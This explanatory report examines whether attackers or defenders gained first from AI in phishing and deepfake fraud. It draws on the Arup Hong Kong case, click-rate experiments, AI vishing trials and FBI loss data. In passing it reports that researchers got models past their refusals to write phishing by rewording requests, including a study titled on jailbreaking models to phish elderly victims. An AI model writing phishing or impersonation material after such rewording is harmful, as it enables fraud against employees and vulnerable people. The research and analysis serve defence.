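# Did attackers adopt AI first in phishing and deepfake fraud?

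## The claim, the Arup fraud and the main positions

Social engineering means deceiving people, rather than breaking software, to get into a computer system or obtain money. Phishing, its best-known form, uses messages that appear legitimate to get recipients to click a link, give up a password or send money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, with facts about that person's job, colleagues or plans. In business email compromise (BEC), a fraudster poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Despite the name, the fraudster may also use a messaging app or a video call. A deepfake is synthetic audio, images or video imitating a real person.

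These frauds all need convincing material, and generative AI produces it cheaply. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a fluent email in a language the fraudster does not speak. Other systems copy a voice or a face from public recordings. For this reason, many people who ask whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more cite these frauds as the clearest case of attackers moving first.

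"First" can mean earliest use, largest gain in effectiveness or most damage. Dates settle which side used AI sooner. The gain in effectiveness is how much AI improved each side's results over what that side managed without it, and measuring it requires experiments with a comparison group. Damage is how much money criminals have taken with the help of AI, compared with all fraud committed without it, and measuring it requires loss records that identify the method.

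Two Hong Kong cases show how much these meanings can differ. Both appear in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature dated 26 June 2024. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a syndicate used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, in a fraud involving HK$200,000. In January 2024, fraudsters used deepfakes to take about HK$200 million from a single company, about a thousand times the amount involved in the loan fraud.

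### The Arup fraud

The company was Arup, a London-based engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees, known for its work on the Sydney Opera House. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to be from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. The message concerned a "confidential transaction", according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. ABC17 News' *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*, a CNN story, reports that the employee at first suspected phishing because the message mentioned secrecy.

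The employee set that doubt aside after being invited to a group video conference. The other people on the call were all fakes who looked and sounded like colleagues the employee knew. The employee then made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts over about a week. South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* puts the total at HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud only when they spoke to head office.

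The money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January. Police described the case to the press in early February without naming the victim, and Arup identified itself on 17 May. A spokesperson told Prakash (2024, *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*) that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images and had not compromised any of the firm's internal systems.

Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told reporters that the fraudsters had found video and audio of their targets on YouTube and prepared the deepfakes in advance, and that the figures on screen had no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). RTHK (2024), the city's public broadcaster, quoted Chan as saying he believed the fraudster had downloaded old videos and used AI to add fake voices. The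 government repeated the finding in June and said that, after giving instructions, the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

The fraud was therefore less of a technical feat than it sounds, and it relied heavily on ordinary office behaviour. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then left in a hurry. In the same article, Senior Inspector Tyler Chan explained that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them. The fraudsters also contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, and told other employees to attend the meeting. It is unclear whether the one-to-one calls were also recordings.

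Nobody appears to have been arrested for the Arup fraud. Early press coverage mentioned six arrests over "such scams", but those seem to have been for a separate loan fraud. Lo, in *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*, describes six arrests over deepfake loan applications made with stolen identity cards, and the government later gave the total for that case as nine. In December 2024, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* reported another 27 arrests, which concerned a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to sell cryptocurrency investments. When the Hong Kong Police Force (2025) presented its deepfake cases in September 2025, it listed arrests for the loan fraud but only the loss for the HK$200 million Arup fraud. The University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis* describes the investigation as still open in late 2025, with no new public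 information about the attacker. The government's June 2024 account didn't mention any recovered money.

The case shows that by January 2024 criminals could use deepfakes to take a very large sum from a large firm without breaking into its computers. It is solid evidence of early use and of serious damage in one instance.

The Arup fraud is much weaker evidence about how effective deepfakes are, since nobody knows how it would have gone without the video. The employee doubted the first message and stopped doubting after the call, which suggests that the deepfakes mattered. But fraudsters also take large sums by simpler means. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (2026) reports that the chief executive of a Singapore-based company transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after criminals impersonated the chairman on WhatsApp, a method that does not in itself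 require a synthetic face or voice. Failures are also harder to see than successes. Dezeen's report cites the Financial Times on a failed deepfake attempt against the advertising agency WPP, and nobody knows how many other attempts failed.

One case also can't show how common deepfake fraud is. Police publicised this one because it was the city's first of its kind and involved a large sum, according to the South China Morning Post's *Everyone looked real*. Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake frauds between January and November 2024, though the true number may be higher because this counts only cases they recognised as deepfakes. The South China Morning Post reported 44,480 scam cases of all kinds for the year. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* puts the year's losses at about HK$9.2 billion, and the Arup loss equals roughly 2 per cent of that.

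Arup is no longer the largest reported loss of this type. According to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026), a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp identity reportedly helped trigger $108 million in transfers from the Italian bank Fideuram, of which about €36 million had not been recovered. In November 2026, US prosecutors accused three people of using AI to impersonate executives and defraud companies of nearly $130 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reported that the three had been arrested in Europe and were awaiting extradition. The charges are unproven, but they make it hard to treat Arup as an isolated case.

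### The case that attackers moved first

The argument that attackers gained most from AI starts from an old trade-off. A fraudster could send a generic message to thousands of people, which cost little but rarely worked, or spend hours researching one person and writing a message that worked well. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, argued that LLMs remove this trade-off. They divided phishing into five phases: collecting targets, gathering information about them, writing the emails, sending them, and checking and improving the results. An LLM can automate each phase, so a personalised message costs about as much as a generic one.

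They also argued that this should favour attackers in particular. They wrote that both sides gain to a comparable degree when a defender uses AI to look for malicious network traffic, but that the attacker gains more when the target is a person, because people can't be patched like software. Training takes time and has to reach every employee.

All three writers returned to the question with a larger team in February 2026. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found that fully automated emails drew about as many clicks as emails by human experts. They also found that an LLM could detect phishing well. If both sides have a capable tool, it is not obvious why either should be ahead, and the team offered four reasons why attackers might be:

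- **Profit.** Automation raises an attacker's expected return directly. In the team's economic model, large campaigns become up to 50 times as profitable.
- **Organisational barriers.** A company that wants AI detection needs infrastructure, policy changes and the trust of its users. A criminal needs none of these and can start at once.
- **Weak safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse malicious requests, but the researchers got round the refusals with simple changes of wording. The models never refused to gather information on a target.
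- **Fast trial and error.** An attacker can send many versions of a message, see which ones people click, and adjust. The team's own tool logged clicks for that purpose.

Heiding and colleagues are making a claim about timing. They think the technology for defence is ready, but they worry that attackers can adopt AI immediately while defenders work through procurement and policy. They say only that this "may" favour attackers in the near term.

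The organisational reason is the most persuasive because it describes a real difference between a criminal and a company, although it is weaker where a mail provider can switch on a better filter for all its customers at once. Weak safeguards let attackers use the same tools as everyone else, which removes a disadvantage but does not put them ahead. Defenders can also learn by trial and error, at least if they are large mail providers that see a great many attacks. The 50-fold increase in profit is a model's estimate and depends on assumptions about victims.

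A UK government assessment also supports the attackers-first view. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government and the public on cyber security, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024, five days before Hong Kong police received the Arup report. The NCSC judged that AI would help attackers primarily with social engineering. Its analysts rated how much each type of attacker would gain at each stage of an attack over two years. They gave the rating "significant uplift" only to low-skilled criminals doing social engineering, phishing and password theft, who were starting from a low base. They expected organised criminal groups to gain very little in writing malware.

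They reasoned that generative AI could already hold a convincing exchange with a victim and write lure documents without the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. They expected that by 2025 everyone, however much they knew about security, would find it difficult to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine.

The NCSC's later assessments gave social engineering less prominence. In May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for social engineering. It also predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not, and gave only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. These judgements fit the view that defences lag. But the report now expected the most significant development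 to come from AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws, and it no longer put social engineering first. By 2026 social engineering was one item among several, listed in Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* with ransomware and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as activities that AI will probably make more efficient.

These are expert forecasts, some of them based on classified intelligence, so they deserve weight, but they are not measurements. The 2024 assessment also had an important caveat, that defensive uses of AI would offset some of the threat, though nobody yet understood by how much.

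### The case that AI polishes an old crime

Arup's own chief information officer, Rob Greig, took a less alarmed view of the fraud. In the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), he called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said it was not a cyberattack in the purest sense. He argued that people have deceived one another for gain since the beginning of written history, and that a deepfake only means somebody successfully pretended to be somebody else.

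Greig did not deny that the tools have improved. Out of curiosity, he tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes, and the result was not very convincing. People who think attackers adopted AI first can point to how little time this took, while those who consider the fraud an old crime can argue that a poor imitation, or a recording, can be enough when the story is good and the boss is in a hurry.

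The argument depends on persuasion being only one step in a fraud. A fraudster who wants a company's money has to reach the right person, get past any filter, tell a believable story, get somebody to authorise the payment, receive it in an account that the criminals control, and move it on before a bank or the police freeze it. AI makes the story easier to produce and more convincing. If fraudsters already had enough good stories but too few usable bank accounts, better stories will not add much to what they steal.

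The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a Singapore case from March 2025 in which fraudsters had the victim sign a non-disclosure agreement and then join a Zoom call with a deepfake of the company's chief executive. The next day the victim sent more than US$499,000 to a local corporate mule account, which is an account criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. Nearly all of the sum then went to accounts in Hong Kong. The deception worked about as well as it had at Arup, but police in the two cities recovered the money, more than 670,000 in Singapore dollars.

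On this view, the useful defences are those that work however convincing the message is. Banks can delay unusual transfers. Companies can require second-channel verification, or confirming a request by a separate route, such as calling a number already on file. Hong Kong police gave similar advice after the Arup fraud, which was exposed by a conversation with head office. Having that conversation before the first of the 15 transfers would probably have prevented the entire loss.

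The NCSC's assessments also support this reading. In 2025 its analysts expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of threat. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency considered AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The argument is weakest on scale. An old kind of crime can still grow a great deal when its costs fall. Criminals can also use AI in the later stages of a fraud. The Hong Kong syndicate of 2022 and 2023 used face-swapping on lenders' remote identity checks, and the police list SIM card registrations among its methods. A technique that fools a lender might also let criminals open bank accounts under false identities, which would supply the mule accounts that the argument assumes are scarce.

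### The case that defenders were first

Another reply to the claim is that defenders adopted AI long before attackers, if AI includes machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. Mail filters used machine learning to separate spam from legitimate messages, and banks used similar methods to pick out suspicious payments, long before criminals could ask a chatbot for a phishing email.

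Published research gives the argument some support, but doesn't go back as far as the argument needs. Heiding and colleagues survey earlier work, including a 2021 study in which Maneriker and others used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, to detect phishing web addresses. In 2022 Misra and Rayz adapted two language models to a collection of 725,000 legitimate and phishing emails. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers were using language models against phishing before most criminals had easy access to one. However, these were research systems, and their publication doesn't show that anyone used them as everyday filters.

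The defenders-first view also depends on what counts as AI. People who say that attackers adopted AI first usually mean models that write messages, not filters that sort them. Even on a broad definition, the view shows only who used AI first. Defenders with a twenty-year head start can still lose ground if a new tool helps attackers more. The head start may matter mainly because organisations that receive AI-written phishing already have automated defences, so an email that fools a volunteer in an experiment may never reach an inbox.

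### Where the positions part

Few of these people dispute that criminals use AI, or that defenders used machine learning before them. They part on three questions of fact.

One question is how well AI-written phishing works, and how much it costs, compared with phishing written by a person. The attackers-first argument holds only if AI makes phishing much more effective or much cheaper, and if the gain lasts beyond the click, when the victim has to hand over something of value.

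The answer also depends on how much real fraud uses AI. If the share is large, or if AI-assisted frauds take much more money than others, there is a strong case that attackers were first, judged by damage. The old-crime view looks better if most losses still come from methods that worked a decade ago, and the Arup fraud alone would not change that.

The remaining question is whether defences lag, and those defences must include bank holds, payment rules and second-channel verification as well as email filters. Heiding and colleagues think good detection exists but organisations will be slow to install it. A reader who thinks defenders adopted AI first believes much of that detection is already running.

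## How well AI-written phishing works in experiments

Experiments can show whether AI makes phishing more persuasive, cheaper or both, so they help answer whether attackers were first, if "first" means gaining the most in effectiveness. Most record the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a test email. This is a reasonable measure of persuasion, but a person who clicks has not yet lost anything.

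### Two trials of automated spear phishing

The best result for AI-written phishing emails comes from an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group received a generic email adapted from real spam, and 12% clicked. The second received an email that the researchers wrote themselves as phishing experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an automated tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, write an individual email, and 54% clicked. The fourth received emails from the same tool that a person had checked and sometimes changed, and 56% clicked.

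AI had improved quickly to reach that level. *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 112 people. Emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote by hand using a set of rules for deception and 19–28% for generic emails.

The later result has two weaknesses. The participants had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails", so they expected messages from strangers. They had also told the researchers their university and field of work, which helped the tool find the right person. A criminal starting from a list of addresses would have neither advantage.

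The groups were also small, at about 25 people each, so a click rate of 54% has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 71%. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but the tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because an experiment this small could miss a substantial difference in either direction.

A formatting mistake also complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended through the rest of the text instead of covering only a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (72%, according to the paper), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference may be due to chance, but if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' 54% click rate is too high and AI may have done better.

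A more basic problem is that everyone in the expert group received the same email. It offered a place on a cross-disciplinary research project, a lure that suits almost anyone at a university. The experiment therefore compared individually researched AI emails with one well-chosen human email, and it doesn't show how AI compares with an expert who researches each target.

Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report also gives a 54% click rate for AI-written phishing, the same figure as in this experiment. The match doesn't prove that Microsoft took the number from the experiment, but the two should not count as independent findings without evidence of a separate trial.

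*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security conference, 2026) describes a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, including researchers, administrators and technical staff. The team started with only email addresses and found public information about 4,010 of the employees. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, turned that information into profiles and then into individual emails. The whole process took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.03 per email.

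These automated emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients. A senior researcher with phishing experience also wrote emails to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and 24.2% of those recipients clicked, more than twice the automated rate. The sample for the researcher's emails was small, but even the bottom of its 95% interval, about 17%, is well above the AI result. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients when an LLM wrote them and 4.1% when a person did.

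The paper's headline claim that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate overstates the gain. Employees with no public information about them could receive only generic emails, and they clicked less than their colleagues, which lowered the click rate for generic emails. Among employees who did have public information, generic emails drew 18 clicks from 264 deliveries (6.8%) when an LLM wrote them and 14 from 283 (4.9%) when a person did. Automated spear phishing had a click rate of 10.4% in the same group, about 1.5 times the rate for the LLM's generic emails and 2.1 times the rate for the human-written ones.

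### Why the results differ so much

Automated emails had a 54% success rate in one experiment and 10% in the other, at a German university. At least four differences could explain the gap. The university ran phishing exercises regularly, and it had warned staff about this one and sent them training material a week before the first email. The German team also used models much weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it assumed an attacker who wanted to keep everything on private machines. Its sample was the entire workforce, including people who were on holiday or too busy to read the message, while the other experiment used volunteers who received a $5 gift card or a donation.

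Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The click rate for human-written emails fell from 54% to 24% between the two studies, which suggests that the setting accounts for a large part of the difference. The rate for AI-written emails fell further, from 54% to 10%, and weaker models are the most likely reason. Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and got better profiles than their own models had produced, and they regard 10% as a lower bound.

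For an untrained workforce and a good model, the true figure probably lies between the two. A company that plans around 54% is relying on results from about 25 volunteers who were expecting email.

### Personalisation matters more than prose

The experiments give little evidence that AI phishing draws more clicks because its language is free of mistakes, at least when compared with emails by competent human writers. In the German trial, generic emails did about equally well whether AI or a person wrote them. Clicks rose when the email was about the recipient.

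*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that best isolates the effect of the writing. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, and the researchers then adjusted the human versions so that sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation matched. The emails went to 9,129 employees of a large public university in the United States and appeared to come from internal accounts. GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 12.15% of recipients and the professional's from 10.92%, a difference that could be due to chance.

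The email's story made a far larger difference. About 21% of recipients clicked when the email seemed to come from their own supervisor, regardless of who wrote it, and fewer than 5% clicked on a job offer from a colleague they didn't know. GPT-4 clearly did better only with a message about glasses for an approaching solar eclipse, with a click rate of 10.3% against 6.7%.

In this trial, 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked also entered data on the page that opened. The rate was 44% for both AI-written and human-written messages.

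Heiding and colleagues provide less direct support, because their generic email differed from the others in both quality and personal detail. But when they asked recipients what made the email seem trustworthy, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups mentioned personalisation, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the generic group.

Some of the gain in the German trial may have come from a more attractive offer, because the personalised emails were mostly invitations to conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones concerned a password reset and a staff survey. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of personal detail. GPT-4o wrote emails for 180 American workers using four levels of information. The lowest level named only the workplace, and the highest added the person's name, job title,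 duties, a coworker and a shared project. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%.

Those are stated intentions from people who knew the emails were simulated phishing, so they are not comparable with real click rates. Their direction is still informative, as are the exceptions, in which wrong details made people suspicious. One participant's email, for example, mentioned lesson plans that the participant never had to write. Poor personalization may also explain a result from Germany, where employees with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the automated emails, half the rate of those with less. The models paraphrased long profiles and lost the kind of specific facts that made emails based on shorter profiles convincing.

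Personalised phishing worked long before LLMs, so AI mainly makes it cheaper. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research one person and write them an email by hand, while their tool did the same work for about four cents. This supports a narrower version of the attackers-first position than its advocates often present. With AI, attackers give up less quality to reach more people, though a skilled person may still write a better email.

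Newer models may widen the gain. The trials that compared AI with human writers all used models that are nearly two years old or older, and even the September 2026 survey used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. AI emails already need much less correction. The researchers judged that 25% of their 2023 emails needed no changes, against 71% a year later. The seven-minute human emails in Germany show that results above 10% were possible with the same public information.

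Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested a more vulnerable group, 108 older volunteers in California. They sent 268 emails written by several models, and 12 people (11%) clicked on one. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. One person who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

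### AI voice calls

Fraud by telephone, or vishing, has always needed a person on every call. An LLM can replace that person if one program turns the victim's speech into text and another turns the model's replies into speech. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built such a system around GPT-4 Turbo and had it call 240 people.

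For ethical reasons, participants played employees of a fictional company and held fictional secrets. The system got sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those who had received no warning about the risk. The rate fell as warnings became more explicit, but 33% of those who received the strongest warning still disclosed sensitive information. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

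These rates are probably too high for real life, since a person has little reason to protect a fictional employer's secret. The researchers say the results don't carry over directly. They also had no human callers for comparison, so they couldn't test whether AI is more persuasive than an ordinary fraudster. The finding about cost is more useful, because if a successful call costs about a dollar, a criminal no longer needs a room full of staff to make thousands of them. The effect of the warnings is encouraging for defenders, although a participant who has just read one is more alert than an employee months after a training course.

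People may also be unable to tell that the caller is a machine. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners 16 short scam recordings, eight with synthetic voices and eight with human ones. The listeners identified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most took six of the synthetic voices for human and five of the human voices for AI. Listeners treated hesitations and filler words as signs of a real person, but both the synthetic and human recordings contained them.

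The sample is tiny, and the synthetic voices were stock ones rather than copies of somebody the listener knew, so the test is weak evidence about cloned voices like the one reported in the Fideuram fraud. A listener who spots a synthetic voice may also still comply with the caller. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls even after voicing suspicion. Listeners who are fooled by the voice may refuse for some other reason.

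### What an AI-written email earns

Click rates and costs come together in an economic model by Heiding and colleagues. In simplified form:

**profit per email = payoff × click rate × conversion rate − labour and other costs**

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker. The team took a payoff of $136 from industry estimates and valued the attacker's time at $2.25 an hour, the global average wage. They assumed that an AI email takes one minute of labour and $0.05 in other costs, and that an expert's email takes 30 minutes and $0.01.

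At a conversion rate of 2.35%, an AI email brings in about $1.72 ($136 × 0.538 × 0.0235), or $1.63 after nine cents in costs. An attacker who handles 60 such emails an hour earns about $98. The expert's email brings in almost the same revenue but takes half an hour of work, so the expert earns only about $1 an hour.

The same formula gives less dramatic results with the German click rates. The two lower rows of the table are this report's own calculations, which keep the payoff, wage and conversion rate but use the seven minutes that the human writer in Germany spent on each email.

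| Click rates from | Writer | Click rate | Labour per email | Profit per email | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | AI | 53.8% | 1 minute | $1.63 | $98 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Human | 54.2% | 30 minutes | $0.60 | $1 |
| Czybik and colleagues | AI | 10.0% | 1 minute | $0.23 | $14 |
| Czybik and colleagues | Human | 24.2% | 7 minutes | $0.50 | $4 |

AI still earns more per hour, but the advantage shrinks from about 80 times to about three. The human now earns more per email.

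The original model's labour cost is also questionable, because it counts 30 minutes for every copy of an email that the experts wrote once and sent to the whole group. If that half hour covers all 24 recipients, the expert's earnings rise from about $1 an hour to about $80, close to the AI figure. A shared email would not suit a large and varied group of targets, as the researchers say, but for a single profession or workplace, a good human template may be nearly as profitable as AI. The claim of a 50-fold gain depends heavily on ignoring that option.

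The conversion rate is the weakest number in the model. None of these AI trials measured it, so the team borrowed values from legitimate online marketing, where the median across industries is 2.35%. At the lowest marketing rate, 0.6%, the German figures fall to a loss of about 35 cents an hour for AI and slightly more for the human. The true rate could also be higher than the median. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing pages by Oest and others, in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. At that rate, the German figures rise to about $55 an hour for AI and $19 for the human. In the American trial, 44% of clickers entered data, but that can't be used as the conversion rate because someone who hands over a password hasn't necessarily lost money.

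The researchers acknowledge that their profit estimates are too high because the model leaves out the time a criminal spends turning a click into cash. They also estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours of skilled work, or $16,120. With their own click rates and a 2.35% conversion rate, an attacker recovers that sum after about 9,900 targets. With the German rate, it takes about 69,000. A large criminal group could target that many people, and one group could sell the tool to many others, but the attack is no longer clearly profitable for somebody working alone.

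The average payoff of $136 also describes ordinary consumer fraud rather than business email compromise, where a single success can be worth millions. When the payoff is that large and there are few targets, the click rate matters much more than a few minutes of labour. If a successful fraud pays $10,000 and the conversion rate stays at 2.35%, an email to one employee is worth about $57 to the attacker at the German click rate for human-written emails and about $23 at the rate for AI-written ones. On those figures, a criminal targeting one finance department would still do better to write the emails by hand.

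## How much real fraud uses AI

If being first means doing the most damage, AI should be involved in a large share of fraud losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were AI-related. They accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

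Dividing the FBI's AI-related figures by its totals gives very different shares for different crimes:

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
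| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, these fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse an investment. This is social engineering, but it is very different from the phishing email and the fake finance chief that people usually cite when they argue that attackers adopted AI first. AI accounts for only about 1% of reported losses from business email compromise.

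The BEC figure is also small enough for one case to change it substantially. Arup's US$25.6 million loss in Hong Kong in 2024 equals about 85% of the AI-related BEC losses that victims reported to the FBI in all of 2025. The three people US prosecutors charged in November 2026 allegedly took more than four times the 2025 figure.

The average AI-related BEC complaint involved about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. AI may help fraudsters take larger sums, but a company that loses a lot of money is also more likely to investigate and discover a deepfake. With only 135 complaints, we can't separate the two explanations.

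The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and about $799 million of the $893 million in losses, although each complaint is supposed to have one crime type. The shares in the table may therefore be too low, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. Even if all the missing money belonged to BEC, AI's share of BEC losses would be only about 4%.

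### Why the FBI's count could be wrong in either direction

IC3 labels a complaint AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the label depends heavily on what victims notice. The recipient of a fluent email can't tell whether an LLM wrote it, and the listeners Bhatti and colleagues tested did worse than chance at telling synthetic voices from human ones. SecureWorld (2026) therefore treats the $893 million as a minimum.

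That goes too far, because a reference to AI in a complaint doesn't show that AI caused the loss. Under the FBI's definition, a complaint about shares in a fake AI company could count even if the fraudster never used AI. A complaint from a victim who wrongly suspects a deepfake could count too. Even when the fraudster did use AI, the victim might have paid without it.

The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the comparison isn't evidence of that, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraud used no AI.

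The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for unreported crimes. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the group's estimates for 2025 as $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share remains 4.3%. The larger figure for AI-enabled fraud therefore doesn't show that AI plays a bigger part in fraud, and it doesn't correct for victims who report a fraud without knowing that AI was involved.

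Official counts of deepfakes are lower still. Hong Kong police recorded three cases in the first 11 months of 2024. In the United States, the FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a fraudster may clone the voice of a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million for 2025. These figures suggest that recognised deepfake fraud is rare, though a single case like Arup can be very expensive.

### AI in the email that filters catch

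*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measures AI use without relying on victims. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They used three programs to estimate whether an LLM wrote each email.

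Such detectors make mistakes, and there is no record of whether a person or an AI wrote a criminal's email. The researchers therefore measured how often each detector wrongly labelled emails as AI when they were sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since people almost certainly wrote those. They also generated their own LLM emails to check that the detectors could recognise them.

All three detectors showed AI use rising steadily after ChatGPT appeared. The most precise one gave a conservative estimate that LLMs were writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of BEC emails by April 2025. In a press release quoted by CybersecAsia, Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said that people still wrote "the vast majority" of BEC emails, which need careful tuning to the victim's situation. This makes economic sense because a fraudster who wants one large payment gains little by saving a few minutes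 of writing.

The 51% figure is weak evidence about fraud losses, because much spam is unwanted advertising. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Cidon said that nobody should be concerned about AI-generated spam for now, as long as it remains text.

The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught. Among emails that reach people, the AI-written share is higher than 14% if AI helps emails get past filters, and lower if Barracuda's filters catch AI-written emails more easily. The data can't show which is the case. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and criminals elsewhere may have less use for a tool that corrects their English.

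Even so, 14% of BEC emails is far more than the 0.5% of BEC complaints that mention AI. This is most likely because victims can't tell when AI wrote ordinary text, although AI-written emails may also succeed less often. If AI-written emails caused losses in proportion to their numbers, they would account for roughly $430 million of the BEC losses reported to the FBI for 2025 instead of $30 million. Emails written by people would still account for the other 86%, and the $430 million would include frauds in which an LLM only corrected the grammar.

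### Vendor figures from 4% to 86%

Some companies that sell protection against phishing publish much higher numbers. KnowBe4, which sells email security and staff training, found some use of AI in 86% of the phishing campaigns it tracked over six months, up from 84% in 2025 and 80% in 2024, according to Paubox's *86% of phishing campaigns now use AI as attacks expand beyond email*. But Hoxhunt, another training company, reports in its *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) that the AI share was under 5% in each of the first 11 months of 2025.

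The companies counted different things. KnowBe4 counts campaigns, and "some use" of AI could cover anything from a whole email to a single translated sentence. Hoxhunt counts emails that got past a filter and that an employee then reported. Its analysts look for visible signs of AI, such as tidy section labels hidden in an email's code, emojis next to the instructions, coloured boxes with a thick left border, and polished, formal language. This method misses plain emails written by an LLM, so Hoxhunt's figure is probably too low. It could also wrongly flag some emails, since human designers make tidy templates too.

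Hoxhunt's share jumped from 4% in November 2025 to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026. A few large campaigns built on similar templates would explain the jump better than thousands of criminals independently changing their methods within a month, especially as the emails shared many design features. The November sample was also smaller than the later ones, although its share matched earlier months.

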